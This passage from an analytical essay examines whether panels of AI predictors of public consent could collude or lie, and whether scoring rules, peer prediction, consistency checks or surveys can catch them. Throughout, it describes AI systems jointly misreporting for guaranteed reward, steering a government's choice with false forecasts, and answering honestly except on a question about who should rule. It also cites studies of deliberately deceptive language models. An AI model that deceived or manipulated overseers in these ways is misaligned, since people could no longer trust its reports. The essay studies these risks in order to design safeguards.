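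The theorem covers only convex problems, in which small improvements always lead towards the best solution, and training a large neural network isn't one of them. Christiano acknowledges that training could produce a system with goals of its own, which might then collude. He also agrees that people who combine several agents with conflicting long-term goals should expect only some compromise between those goals. He and Yudkowsky therefore seem to have fairly similar views about such agents. They disagree more about whether developers have to build them.

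Since 2015, developers have moved some way towards building AI systems that pursue long-term goals. Reid and colleagues attribute much of current agents' ability to training that improves how they plan and carry out multi-step tasks. A vending agent that pursues profit for a simulated year is quite unlike Christiano's system, which is trained only to answer the question it is given. A government could still ask for predictors trained purely to forecast, but it would have to check that the company hadn't adapted a general agent instead.

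A middle position holds that two unconstrained superintelligent players would almost certainly collude, and that the chance rises towards certainty as they become more capable. But a large group might resist collusion if its designers carefully arranged the members' roles, information and channels of communication. This view allows the predictors to have goals, as long as the structure keeps them from acting on the goals they share.

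No experiment has tested this with superintelligent systems, but it seems the most plausible position because it fits both Drexler's logic and Christiano's loopholes. It gives little reason to trust the panel in the example, which is small and has no dedicated critics. All five predictors know what is at stake, and one honest report of 45% wouldn't bring their average below 50%.

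## Can scoring rules stop predictors from agreeing on a false answer?

Drexler hoped that people could make collusion a losing strategy. The most precise attempts to do this use scoring rules, formulas that set a forecaster's reward once people know what happened. The reward could be money for the company that built the predictor, or the number that training pushes the predictor to increase. The reward can only influence a system that pursues it, and a superintelligent predictor with its own goals might not.

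Suppose the country votes on AI-drafted laws, so there is an outcome to score. Each predictor now forecasts the chance that the proposal will pass, not the share of people who support it. For example, a predictor that estimates support at 52% with high confidence would put the chance of passing close to 100%.

### Rewarding one forecaster for honesty

Rewarding a forecaster in proportion to the probability it gave to whatever happened encourages exaggeration. *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (Edwards, 2024) gives the example of an expert who thinks an event is 65% likely and earns a dollar for each percentage point assigned to the actual outcome. On average, the expert earns $54.50 by reporting 65% and $65 by claiming to be certain.

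The quadratic rule, published by Glenn Brier in 1950, removes this temptation by penalising the square of the error. If p is the reported chance that the proposal passes, the rewards are:

if it passes: 1 − (1 − p)²

if it fails: 1 − p²

Now suppose the predictor believes that the chance is b. Weighting the two rewards by b and 1 − b gives:

expected reward = 1 − b(1 − b) − (p − b)²

The predictor's report affects only the last term, which is smallest when p equals b. If a predictor believes the chance is 30%, its expected score is 0.79 points if it reports 30%, but only 0.70 if it reports 60%. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster acting alone maximizes its expected score by reporting its true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. The quadratic rule is strictly proper, as are many others.

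These rules reward predictors for reporting their actual estimates, so they don't directly prevent honest mistakes. If a predictor wrongly estimates the chance of consent at 80%, reporting 80% still gives it the best expected score under that estimate.

### A guaranteed profit from lying together

In 1983, the decision theorist Simon French noticed that the quadratic rule fails when forecasters can cooperate. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, illustrate this with three experts who put the chance of rain at 40%, 50% and 90%. If three predictors held those beliefs about the vote, their total rewards would be:

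| | Proposal passes | Proposal fails |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reports of 40%, 50% and 90% | 2.38 | 1.78 |
| All three report 60% | 2.52 | 1.92 |

They gain 0.14 points by lying, whatever happens. This is arbitrage, meaning joint misreporting that raises a group's total reward whatever the outcome.

The three predictors profit by removing their disagreement. Their total penalty has two parts, one that depends on how far their average forecast is from the outcome and one that depends on how far their individual forecasts are from that average. The average is 60% either way, so the first part doesn't change. The second part falls from 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.14 to zero when all three report 60%.

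Each predictor would still lower its own expected score by misreporting. The one with an estimate of 40% would lose an expected 0.04 points by reporting 60%, so its company would want compensation from the others. Rival companies could agree to share the rewards so that each receives what it would have earned from honest reports plus a third of the extra 0.14 points. A company that built all three predictors wouldn't need an agreement, because it would collect the total.

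In *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, Chun and Shachter (2011) extended French's observation to any yes-or-no event and any strictly proper scoring rule. They proved that forecasters who disagree can always raise their combined score, whatever the outcome, by agreeing on a common report. Under the quadratic rule, the gain grows with the square of the disagreement, so two forecasters who believe 20% and 80% gain nine times as much by both reporting 50% as two who believe 40% and 60%.

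The forecasters don't have to know about the scheme. Chun and Shachter describe a website that collects forecasts and promises to pay each person what their own forecast would have earned. The website then submits the same figure for everyone. It profits whenever the forecasts differ, and it needs no information about the event to do so.

Penalizing forecasts of the level of support by the square of their error has the same weakness. In the earlier example, the five predictors reported 57%, 58%, 60%, 61% and 64%. If they all report 60% instead, their total penalty falls by 30 squared points, whether true support is 45% or 65%.

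The harm this does depends on what the government wants to learn. Chun and Shachter point out that if it uses the quadratic rule and only needs the average, colluders who report their average don't mislead it. But the matching reports give a false impression of consensus, and a government that would have investigated reports of 40%, 50% and 90% might not investigate three reports of 60%. It also couldn't learn which predictors deserve more weight, and Douven's method for combining forecasts requires that information.

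The average isn't entirely safe either. Neyman and Roughgarden calculate that the three experts would be certain to profit from any common report between 54.6% and 63.7%. A group with an outside reason to favour the proposal could therefore report the top of that range and still profit.

### Paying the difference between two scores

With two predictors, there is a simple remedy. Each receives its own quadratic score minus the other's:

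first predictor's reward = first score − second score

second predictor's reward = second score − first score

Zero-sum scoring rewards each of two predictors with its own score minus the other's. Their rewards always add up to zero, so they can't increase the total by agreeing on a lie. Each predictor has the same incentive to be honest as it would without the subtraction, because its own report doesn't affect the other's score.

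The rule extends naturally to a larger panel by subtracting the average score of all the other predictors from each predictor's score. The panel's total is still zero, so the predictors can't all gain together, but some can gain at the expense of the rest.

Suppose the three predictors that believe 40%, 50% and 90% belong to a panel of five, and all three report 60%. Their own scores rise by 0.14 points in total. Half of this cancels because each colluder's improvement also counts against the other two. The group gains the other half, 0.07 points, and the two predictors outside it lose the same amount.

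Chun and Shachter proved that this happens in general. Their version subtracts the whole panel's average score, which changes only the scale of the rewards. Any group of two or more predictors that disagree can gain by colluding if it leaves somebody out. In a large panel, the group that gains most contains half of the predictors, since a larger one has fewer outsiders to take points from.

### A rule for larger panels

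Chun and Shachter thought it unlikely that any strictly proper rule could prevent arbitrage altogether. Neyman and Roughgarden later found one. For a panel of m predictors, each one's reward is:

own score − (m − 1)² × (score of the others' average forecast) + α × (probability that this average gave to the actual result)

Here α can be any negative number or any large enough positive number. The second and third terms depend only on what the other predictors report, so each predictor acting alone still does best by reporting honestly.

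The multiplier (m − 1)² prevents colluders from profiting by hiding their disagreement. In a panel of five, one predictor's report makes up a quarter of the average that determines another's penalty, so its square is scaled down to a sixteenth. Multiplying by 16 restores it to full size. When two colluders add up their rewards, the square of each report appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so the squares cancel and their reports affect the total only through their sum. If one believes 40% and the other 60%, and both report 50%, the sum is unchanged and they gain nothing.

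Neyman and Roughgarden prove that a similar cancellation works for groups of any size. A group can still change its total reward by moving its average forecast, but under the formula any such change lowers that total in at least one outcome, so the group cannot guarantee itself a gain.

The scoring rule can still give predictors a strong incentive to agree on a false answer. With five predictors, each one's reward depends much more on the others' errors than on its own, so each benefits when the others are wrong. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives an extreme case in which every forecaster is certain of the result. Suppose all five predictors are certain that the proposal will fail. If they report this and are right, each receives about −15 points when α is close to zero. If they all report that it is certain to pass, each receives 0.

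This doesn't count as arbitrage, because the liars would do worse than honest predictors if the proposal passed, though they are certain it won't. Neyman and Roughgarden call the broader problem expected arbitrage, meaning a joint lie that every member expects to increase the group's total reward. It can arise under their rule for any value of α. If all five predictors consider the vote a toss-up, each expects to gain 3.75 points if they all report that the proposal is certain to pass.

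Each predictor could score even higher by breaking such an agreement. When all five are certain of failure, a predictor that expects the other four to lie would gain one more point by being honest. This is another prisoner's dilemma. The agreement is worth about 15 points to each member, so copies of one model that expect to make the same choice might all lie, as in the earlier game with two copies.

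### Does random pairing close the gap?

Edwards claims to have solved the problem of expected arbitrage. Once all the forecasts are in, the organiser randomly pairs the predictors and pays each its own quadratic score minus its partner's, so no predictor can know its partner in advance. In a variant, the organiser arranges the predictors in a random circle and pays each its own score minus that of the predictor before it.

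Edwards's proof for pairs shows that two predictors matched with each other can't gain by colluding, since their rewards always add up to zero. But two predictors can also collude when the draw matches them with outsiders, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

Suppose one colluder believes the chance of passing is 40% and the other believes it is 60%. If they are honest, their quadratic scores add up to 1.48 whether the proposal passes or fails. If both report 50%, the scores add up to 1.50. Their partners' scores are subtracted in either case and don't change, so the colluders gain 0.02 points whatever happens. (Edwards uses a version of the rule with doubled penalties, in which the totals are 0.96 and 1.00.)

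If the draw matches the colluders with each other, their total is zero whether they lie or not. In a panel of six, this happens one time in five. They gain the other 80% of the time and never lose, so their collusion is a form of arbitrage.

The circle has a similar flaw. Edwards's proof assumes that colluders must sit next to one another, but they can sit apart. Two colluders who sit apart gain the same 0.02 points. If they are neighbours, they may gain or lose, depending on who comes first and how the vote goes. Averaged over the possible orders, they still gain whichever way the vote goes.

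Unlike Neyman and Roughgarden's rule, Edwards's methods stop the whole panel from profiting together. But smaller groups can still profit, so it still seems open whether any strictly proper rule can prevent expected arbitrage by every group.

### Forecasts that change the result

All of these rules assume that the forecasts don't affect the vote. If the government publishes the forecasts, they might affect it, and a proper scoring rule can then reward dishonesty even with only one predictor.

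Suppose that the proposal's true chance of passing rises steadily from 20% if the published forecast is 0% to 80% if the forecast is 100%. Only a forecast of 50% matches the chance that results from publishing it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) defines an honest forecast as one that is still correct after people have reacted to it.

Under the quadratic rule, the honest forecast of 50% has an expected reward of 0.75, the lowest of any forecast. A forecast of 0% or 100% has an expected reward of 0.80. The predictor does better by pushing the vote towards a predictable result, even though its forecast is then 20 points off. Both directions have the same expected reward, so an outside interest in the proposal could easily decide which way the predictor pushes.

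A predictor trained only on past votes would never have been rewarded for influencing one. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes how it could learn to do so anyway. It might search for the forecast with the highest expected score, and that search could take the forecast's effects into account. Competition between companies might also favour predictors that happen to influence events. Or a predictor might behave well on historical data and differently once it detects that people will act on its forecasts.

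The government could keep the forecasts secret until after the vote, which would stop them from influencing voters. But it would still need to see them itself if it wanted to use them to decide what to put to a vote.

### Steering the government's choice

Suppose the government is choosing between two versions of the proposal. The AI would draft only technical regulations under the limited version and every law under the full version. The government wants to hold a vote on whichever is more likely to pass, and it asks one predictor about both. The limited version has a 50% chance of passing and the full version has a 25% chance.

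If the predictor is honest, the government chooses the limited version, and the predictor's expected score is 0.75. Suppose instead it claims that the limited version has only a 20% chance and tells the truth about the full version. The government then chooses the full version, whose result is easier to predict, and the predictor's expected score rises to 0.81. Nobody discovers the lie, because the limited version never goes to a vote.

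This example adapts one that the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm gave in 2010, using a different scoring rule. Their proof shows that if the government always chooses the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee both honest advice from a single predictor and the right choice.

Hudson discusses two ways to avoid this problem. The government could choose at random, giving every option some chance, so that any lie might be exposed. But it would then have to be willing to carry out even terrible options. It could also reward the predictor according to how good the result is. That requires a precise measure of what people want, and a government that had one would have much less need for predictors of consent.

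### Making predictors compete

Hudson's own solution is to use at least two predictors and reward each with its score minus the average score of the others. If the government chooses a more predictable option, all the scores rise equally and the differences stay the same. The predictors then have nothing to gain from steering the choice.

That isn't quite enough, because the predictors could all tell the same lie and have no reason to correct it. Hudson therefore adds a rule that the government, when choosing, believes the most favourable forecast for each option. If all the predictors know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium the government chooses the option it would have chosen with full information, and every predictor reports the truth about that option.

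The proof relies on every predictor's expected reward being zero in equilibrium. If a predictor could earn more than that by changing its report, the situation wouldn't be an equilibrium. Suppose both predictors claim that the limited version has a 20% chance, and one then switches to the true figure of 50%. The government would believe it and choose the limited version. The honest predictor's expected score would then be 0.09 points higher than the other's, so the shared lie isn't an equilibrium.

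Exaggeration fails for a similar reason. If one predictor gives the full version a 60% chance, the government believes it and chooses that version. Another predictor can report the true 25% without changing the choice, and would beat the first by about 0.12 points on average.

This leaves the predictors free to be somewhat inaccurate about options the government doesn't choose. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike and all predictors alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this result, so developers are unlikely to create the right incentives by accident.

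The options also need to be specific. If "the limited version" could mean many different texts, a predictor could use its forecast to influence which text the government picks. Hudson shows that the government can choose from a long list by repeatedly splitting it in half and asking which half contains the better option. Choosing among a thousand texts would take about ten comparisons.

Believing the most favourable forecast is a risky way to check a claim of consent, because one predictor that cared more about the proposal than about its score could get the full version onto the ballot by itself. Hudson shows that if there are only two predictors, a government with ordinary preferences can use the average forecast instead. In a larger panel, one honest predictor may not move the average far enough to expose a shared lie. The guarantee then requires either some randomness in whose forecasts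 count or predictors that can work together to expose the lie.

### A test in a toy world

Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker with random preferences tended to choose the actions that looked best given the forecasts. Training took into account how each forecast affected the decision, so the models could learn to steer it.

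Models trained in the ordinary way learned to steer. Their forecasts for the chosen actions became the most accurate of any method, but their accuracy across all actions improved early and then fell sharply. The decision-maker's results stopped improving early, at a lower level than with zero-sum training. With zero-sum training, the models improved on both accuracy measures and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

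In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Zero-sum training between two slightly different forecasts reduced steering faster and further than removing the reward for it. The results held when the decision-maker averaged the forecasts and when Hudson used the quadratic rule.

The competing forecasts all came from a single model, however. Hudson made them differ by randomly switching off parts of the network. The experiment shows that the incentive works in training, but it didn't include rivals that had their own information or a chance to collude.

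### When the predictors know different things

The theorem's assumption that every predictor knows the true probabilities is very strong. Without it, the incentive to steer can return even with two predictors.

Suppose one predictor knows that the true chances are 50% for the limited version and 25% for the full one, while the other knows nothing and reports 50% for both. The government averages their forecasts. If the informed predictor is honest, the government chooses the limited version, on which both have reported 50%, so the informed predictor earns nothing. If it instead claims that the limited version has only a 20% chance, the averages become 35% for the limited version and 37.5% for the full one. The government then chooses the full version, on which the informed predictor has the greater advantage and expects to win by 0.06 points.

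Real predictors would differ less than this, and Hudson hopes to relax the assumption in future work. Two copies of the same model would have almost identical knowledge, but they would also share nearly all their mistakes.

In a panel of three or more, differing beliefs also make arbitrage possible again. The example in which three of five predictors gained 0.07 points by all reporting 60% used Hudson's scoring rule. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies to predictors that all know the truth and so have no disagreement to hide. But a government using this rule with five real predictors would have to expect some of them to coordinate their reports.

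Neyman and Roughgarden's rule would prevent that arbitrage, but it isn't zero-sum, so it brings back the incentive to steer the government's choice. When five honest predictors agree, each receives −15 times its quadratic score, plus the term with α. All five therefore earn more if the government chooses the version whose result is hardest to predict.

With only two predictors, paying each one the difference between its score and the other's prevents arbitrage and, if they have the same information, steering. A government might therefore do better with two predictors than with five. It would lose little information if their errors were as correlated as in the earlier example (r = 0.8), where five predictors were equivalent to 1.2 independent ones, since two would be equivalent to 1.1.

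### Shared mistakes and outside interests

Zero-sum scoring does little about errors that all the predictors share. Suppose every predictor sincerely puts a proposal's chance of passing at 80% when it is really 20%. Their scores are identical, so each receives zero whether the proposal passes or fails, and the competition puts no pressure on them to look for the mistake. A predictor that discovered the true chance would expect to gain 0.36 points by reporting it, but one that believes 80% expects to lose by reporting anything lower.

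Real predictors rarely make exactly the same error. The nine models that overstated Harris's popularity, for example, gave quite different figures. Competition would reward the predictor that was least wrong. The government could also record the ordinary quadratic scores, which would be low for the whole panel if the proposal failed. A single failure would prove little, though, since events with an 80% chance don't happen one time in five. Revealing the bias would take many votes on similar proposals.

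The other weakness is that predictors can compete for points and still benefit from the same government decision. In the earlier example, five predictors each had an equal chance of getting a job worth 100 points if the proposal passed. Suppose they all correctly estimate its chance of passing at 20%, and the government will hold the vote only if their average forecast is above 50%. Each predictor gains 4 points on average if the vote is held and nothing if it is cancelled.

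If all five report 80%, their scores cancel out and the government holds the vote. One predictor could then switch to an honest 20% and gain 0.36 points. The average would fall only to 68%, so the vote would still take place. If a second did the same, the average would fall to 56%, and the vote would still go ahead. But if a third became honest, the average would fall to 44% and the government would cancel the vote. Honesty would spare that third predictor a loss of 0.18 points on its score but make it give up 4 points, so it keeps lying.

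The scoring rule has made two of the five predictors honest, but the panel still gives the wrong answer. The government could fix this by making the scores more than 22 times as valuable. That might be affordable when the prize is a contract to draft laws, but it is hard to imagine a reward large enough to outweigh permanent rule over a country.

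## How can a prediction be checked if no vote is held?

The scoring rules described so far all need a result. If the government cancels the vote because five predictors reported that people would say yes, there is no result, and the predictors can't lose points for being wrong.

Reviews of restaurants and films have a similar problem, since no later event reveals how good a meal or film was. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed scoring each reviewer against another, and called this the peer-prediction method. It also considered cases where an outcome exists but depends on the reports. For example, an admissions committee member who can veto applicants can always make the outcome match a negative rating. Predictors whose reports can get a vote cancelled have much the same power.

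### Scoring predictors against each other

In peer prediction, the organiser works out what each person's report implies about the other person's report, and scores that implied forecast with a proper scoring rule. Simply paying for agreement would be a mistake, because a buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller will still expect the next buyer to have a good one, and so would be tempted to hide the problem.

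Miller and colleagues' numerical example also applies to predictors. Suppose a majority would accept half of all proposals. Two predictors study each proposal, and each privately concludes "yes" for 85% of the proposals a majority would accept and 45% of those it would reject. If one predictor concludes yes, there is a 71% chance that the other does too. If it concludes no, there is still a 54% chance that the other concludes yes, so a reward for agreement would lead it to say yes anyway.

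The organiser therefore treats "yes" as a forecast that the other predictor will say yes with 71% probability, and "no" as a forecast of 54%. Under the quadratic rule, the first predictor earns:

| | Other predictor says yes | Other predictor says no |
|---|---|---|
| This predictor says yes | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| This predictor says no | 0.78 | 0.71 |

If the other predictor reports honestly, a predictor that concludes the answer is no has an expected score of 0.75 points for reporting no and 0.72 for reporting yes, so honest reporting gives it the higher expected score.

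### Full marks for the same mistake

Now suppose that both predictors learned from the same enthusiastic text, which leads them to conclude that people would say yes to anything involving AI. In fact, only 45% of people would accept AI-drafted laws. Both predictors honestly answer yes, and each earns 0.92 points, the highest score in the table. If one of them corrected its mistake and answered no, the scheme would lower its score to 0.78.

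Miller and colleagues assume that reviewers' impressions are independent once the product's true quality is fixed, so two reviewers make the same mistake only by coincidence. Rival predictors that share training text don't meet that condition.

The scheme also rewards collusion. If both predictors say yes to everything, each earns 0.92 points every time, while an honest pair averages 0.78. Neither can gain by breaking the arrangement alone, so it is an equilibrium. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) names equilibria other than honesty as one of two main obstacles to using peer prediction in practice. The other is that the organiser must know in advance how reports relate to the truth and to each other. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) addresses the first obstacle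 by choosing the scoring rule so that honesty has a higher expected reward than any other equilibrium. This doesn't help with a shared error, because the predictors that make it are already reporting honestly.

### Asking predictors what the others will say

In 2004, Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed a method he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer it. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* lists artistic judgements, chess, medical diagnoses and forecasts of political events among the method's applications.

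The extra question can sometimes identify a correct minority answer. Suppose four predictors answer that people would accept AI-drafted laws, and each estimates that 95% of predictors will agree. The fifth answers that people wouldn't, but it accounts for the others' bias and estimates that 80% of predictors will answer "yes". On average, the five estimate that 8% will answer "no", but 20% do. "No" is therefore the surprisingly common answer, even though only one of the five predictors gave it.

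This works only if at least one of the five predictors avoids the mistake, because otherwise none of them will disagree. A lone dissenter that is wrong could also win in the same way. *Collective Revelation* explains that results of this type assume that people's opinions come from independent random events, as if each person tossed a separate coin, and that everyone knows the odds. Predictors trained on the same text don't fully meet the independence assumption, because their predictions come partly from the same toss.

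### Comparing answers to many questions

Later methods give two predictors many similar questions and reward them when one predictor's answers carry information about the other's. A predictor that says yes to everything gets no reward, because a constant answer carries no information.

Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, study a leading version, determinant mutual information. For yes-or-no questions, let a be the share on which both predictors say yes, d the share on which both say no, and b and c the shares on which they differ in each direction. The average reward is proportional to:

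(ad − bc)²

If both always say yes, a is 1, the other shares are 0, and the reward is 0. Suppose half of the proposals are acceptable and each predictor is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a and d are each 0.34, b and c are each 0.16, and the reward is 0.0081. If they make exactly the same mistakes, a and d are each 0.5 and the reward is 0.0625. Predictors with identical errors therefore earn almost eight times as much as equally accurate predictors with independent errors.

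Aznag and colleagues prove that any pattern of reports from two predictors could have arisen if both saw a common signal perfectly and one of them then blurred it. The method rewards predictors for passing that signal on, whether or not it is the truth.

The method also needs several questions of the same kind. Aznag and colleagues show that no useful measure of this type can be estimated without bias from three or fewer yes-or-no questions, and that only the determinant can be with four or five. An older scheme is truthful only with infinitely many similar, independent questions, according to *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025). The theory also assumes that each predictor follows one strategy throughout. A predictor that cared about who rules could break this assumption by answering 99 questions about traffic and taxes honestly and lying on a hundredth question about who should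 rule.

*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) instead proposes that the organiser estimate the average bias in the other predictors' reports, correct for it, and use the result in place of the truth. This could correct a shared bias if the estimate were accurate. But when the reports are the only information, the estimate again depends on assumptions about how the predictors' errors are related.

### Trials with language models

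Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to AI. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) scores language models across many tasks with the determinant measure. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a separate model, the expert, to judge how informative an answer is. The expert estimates how likely model B's answer is, then reads model A's answer and estimates again. Model A's reward is:

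log P(B's answer, given A's answer) − log P(B's answer)

In one experiment, researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers. They then retrained it to prefer answers that scored well under this formula, using an expert model about one-sixtieth its size and no answer key. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than retraining on the verdicts of an ordinary AI judge with 7 billion parameters.

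A weak expert was an advantage. Ordinary AI judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the gap was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror who can't solve the case alone and relies heavily on the witness, so honest testimony helps a lot and false testimony does a lot of damage. This is encouraging for people facing a superintelligence, since they would be the weak party.

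The theorems cover only the case where one participant lies and the rest are honest. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive model scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive models scored better. With a much smaller expert, honest models still mostly scored better, although the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

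The correlation between scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.66 across science and mathematics topics and 0.33 across other topics. It was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues didn't test forecasts of public opinion, but those seem closer to the topics on which the method did badly.

### Two worlds with identical reports

The problem of shared errors isn't specific to any one scoring formula. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores and disagreements of a panel of AI judges cannot identify an error common to the whole panel without an external anchor or further assumptions. An external anchor is evidence about people's real choices that doesn't come from the predictors.

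The proof is short. Every report is the true value plus an error. If someone adds 10 points to the true value and subtracts 10 from every predictor's error, all the reports stay the same. So for any world that fits the reports, there is another that fits them equally well:

| Proposal | Panel's average report | True support in world A | True support in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI drafts the laws | 60% | 60% | 45% |
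| AI rewrites the laws in plain language | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| People review every AI decision | 55% | 55% | 70% |

In world A, the panel is right about everything. In world B, it overstates support for AI-drafted laws by 15 points and understates support for human review by the same amount. Its errors average zero in both worlds, so knowing that the panel is unbiased overall wouldn't help us tell which world we are in.

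The individual reports are also the same in both worlds, for example 57%, 58%, 60%, 61% and 64% support for AI-drafted laws. Any average, measure of spread or correlation that an analyst calculates from them is therefore the same too.

If we assume that the predictors' errors are independent and typically 6 points, world A is far more plausible, because all five are very unlikely to be 12 to 19 points too high at once. But correlated error violates the assumption of independence, and we can't tell from the reports whether that assumption holds.

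### Asking the question both ways

The government can at least check whether the predictors contradict themselves. It could ask each one whether a majority would accept the proposal and, in a separate conversation, whether a majority would not. The correct answer is yes to only one of these questions, so a predictor that answers yes to both must be wrong about one. If two predictors both answer yes to both, they share an error, even if the government doesn't know which answer is wrong.

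Gorbett and colleagues use this idea to calculate a guaranteed minimum for false agreement. Their example uses 100 pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72." If two models both accept the false claim in ten pairs, and both also accept the true claim in six of those, the check proves six shared errors and misses the other four.

A consistency check misses answers that are consistent but false. In the running example, each honest predictor estimates that 60% would accept AI-drafted laws, so it answers yes to the first question and no to the second. Both answers are wrong, but all five predictors pass the check. Colluding predictors would also pass, unless they carelessly gave inconsistent answers.

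Gorbett and colleagues measured how much of two models' false agreement the check could prove on four datasets:

| | Proved by the check | Both models consistent but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Models' own answers | 71–98% | 0–5% |
| Answers adjusted for a bias towards yes | 30–78% | 1–29% |
| Probes of the models' internal activity | 5–77% | 1–73% |

In the remaining cases, one model contradicted itself while the other was consistently wrong. The government would know that one predictor was unreliable, but it couldn't prove that the other had made a mistake.

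The first row makes the check look better than it is, because the models said yes too readily and so often contradicted themselves. The check catches this well, but a predictor that doesn't say yes too readily could still be badly wrong about the public. After the adjustment, typically 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted on the three harder datasets were false, and the check could prove only 2% to 11%. The check is weakest for predictors trained to be consistent, because they rarely contradict themselves even when they are wrong.

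The two questions also need to specify the same public, date and information. Otherwise, a predictor could say that a majority would accept the proposal (after a year of discussion) and that a majority would not (today), and both answers could be true.

### Asking a random sample of people

The most direct external anchor is a survey of randomly chosen citizens. If opinion is about evenly split and n people answer, the typical sampling error is 50/√n percentage points. This makes it possible to express a panel's precision as a number of people. The table uses the earlier assumptions, a typical error of 6 points for each predictor and no constant bias:

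| | Typical error (points) | Random sample with the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| One predictor | 6.0 | 69 people |
| Five predictors, r = 0.8 | 5.5 | 83 people |
| Unlimited predictors, r = 0.8 | 5.4 | 87 people |
| Unlimited predictors, r = 0.4 | 3.8 | 174 people |
| Five independent predictors | 2.7 | 347 people |
| Survey of 1,000 people | 1.6 | 1,000 people |

At r = 0.8, adding four predictors to the first increases precision as much as interviewing 13 more people. Adding any number of predictors beyond those five increases it at most as much as interviewing about four more people.

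If true support is 45%, a random sample of 87 people would still show a majority in favour about 17% of the time. A sample of 1,000 would do so less than 0.1% of the time. An average prediction of 60% from the AI panel would be more than nine standard errors away from the larger survey's result, so the shared mistake would be obvious.

Even these assumptions may overrate the panel. When the answers of the six models that simulated South Korean citizens were averaged, they were typically off by about 21 points, which is about the error expected from asking six random people.

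Real surveys are also less precise than the formula implies. The American state polls described earlier were typically off by about 3.5 points, which is the precision of an ideal sample of about 200 people. That is still more than twice the sample size that an unlimited panel is equivalent to at r = 0.8.

A survey can also improve predictors' incentives. Miller and colleagues note that if the organiser had independent information, it could pay reviewers for predicting that. A government could collect forecasts on 50 proposals, then survey people about five chosen at random. Predictors would earn points for matching the public's answers instead of each other's forecasts. The survey should always cover the proposal to hand over lawmaking, though, since a predictor might behave differently on that one.

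A survey's own error can distort a measurement of how correlated the predictors' errors are. Afrin and Shihab show that noise in an anchor, here the survey, looks just like an error shared by every judge, here the predictors. Suppose five predictors have independent errors of 6 points, and the government compares them with a survey that has an error of 5 points. The survey's error enters every comparison, so the predictors' errors appear to have a correlation of 25/(36 + 25), or 0.41, when the true figure is zero. The government can avoid this by using two surveys with independent errors and, for each pair of predictors, comparing one with the first survey and the other with the second.

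Other AI models are a poor substitute for the surveys. Afrin and Shihab compared two AI judges from different families as possible anchors. The correlation between their rankings was 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to prefer opposite answers.

### Votes on parts of the proposal, and past votes

People may answer a survey differently from how they would vote when something depends on the result, so the government could hold a real vote on something smaller. One region might vote on a one-year trial, or the whole country might vote on letting the AI draft only technical regulations. The result would be binding consent to that smaller step and would also test the predictors' forecasts.

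Support for each part of a proposal doesn't guarantee support for the whole. Suppose a proposal covers tax, traffic and criminal law, and people accept it only if they accept all three parts. If 80% accept each part, support for the whole could be from 40% to 80%, depending on whether the same people object to each part, so the full proposal could lose a vote even though each part would win one. Similarly, a region that accepts a trial it can end next year hasn't accepted a permanent arrangement.

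Checking predictions against past votes costs less than holding new ones, but it works only if the predictors haven't seen the results. The models in the South Korean study, for example, could all recall what the real panel on nuclear power had recommended. A government would need votes held after the predictors' training ended, or predictors trained only on text from before the votes.

If the average of the five predictors is typically 5.5 points off, 20 comparable votes would be enough to estimate a constant bias to within about 1.2 points. Proving that the remaining errors are small takes far more data. Afrin and Shihab tried to calculate a guaranteed limit on how badly a panel's errors could mislead people choosing the best of several answers. With 80 pairs of checked answers, the limit was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a precise one would take about 100,000 pairs, which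 is far more than the number of referendums any country has held.

The larger problem is that past votes were on other subjects. Gorbett and colleagues trained a program to recognise false agreement from labelled examples. They measured how often it ranked a false agreement as more suspicious than a correct one, so guessing would score 0.5. The program scored 0.82 on the kind of claim it was trained on and about 0.64 on kinds it hadn't seen. In about one in six of the unfamiliar cases, it did worse than guessing. A correction learned from referendums on taxes and nuclear power could similarly fail on the question of rule by an AI, or push the forecast the wrong way.

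### How a survey can mislead

A random sample is only random if the people chosen answer. Suppose 45% of the public would accept AI-drafted laws, but 25% of supporters reply to the survey and only 18% of opponents do, perhaps because opponents distrust anything connected with the AI. Support among those who reply would be 53%. Inviting ten times as many people would reduce the random error in that figure but not the bias.

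The government could avoid making any assumption about the people who don't reply only if the response rate were far higher than ordinary surveys achieve. If support among those who replied were 45%, for example, more than 91% of the sample would have to reply before the government could rule out a majority in favour.

People may also answer without knowing what they would be accepting. The government could give half of a 1,000-person sample a full explanation, including whether parliament could take the power back. The difference between the two halves would have a typical error of about 3.2 percentage points, so the survey could detect a large effect of the information but not a small one. If the claimant writes the explanation, the answers are no longer independent of the claimant.

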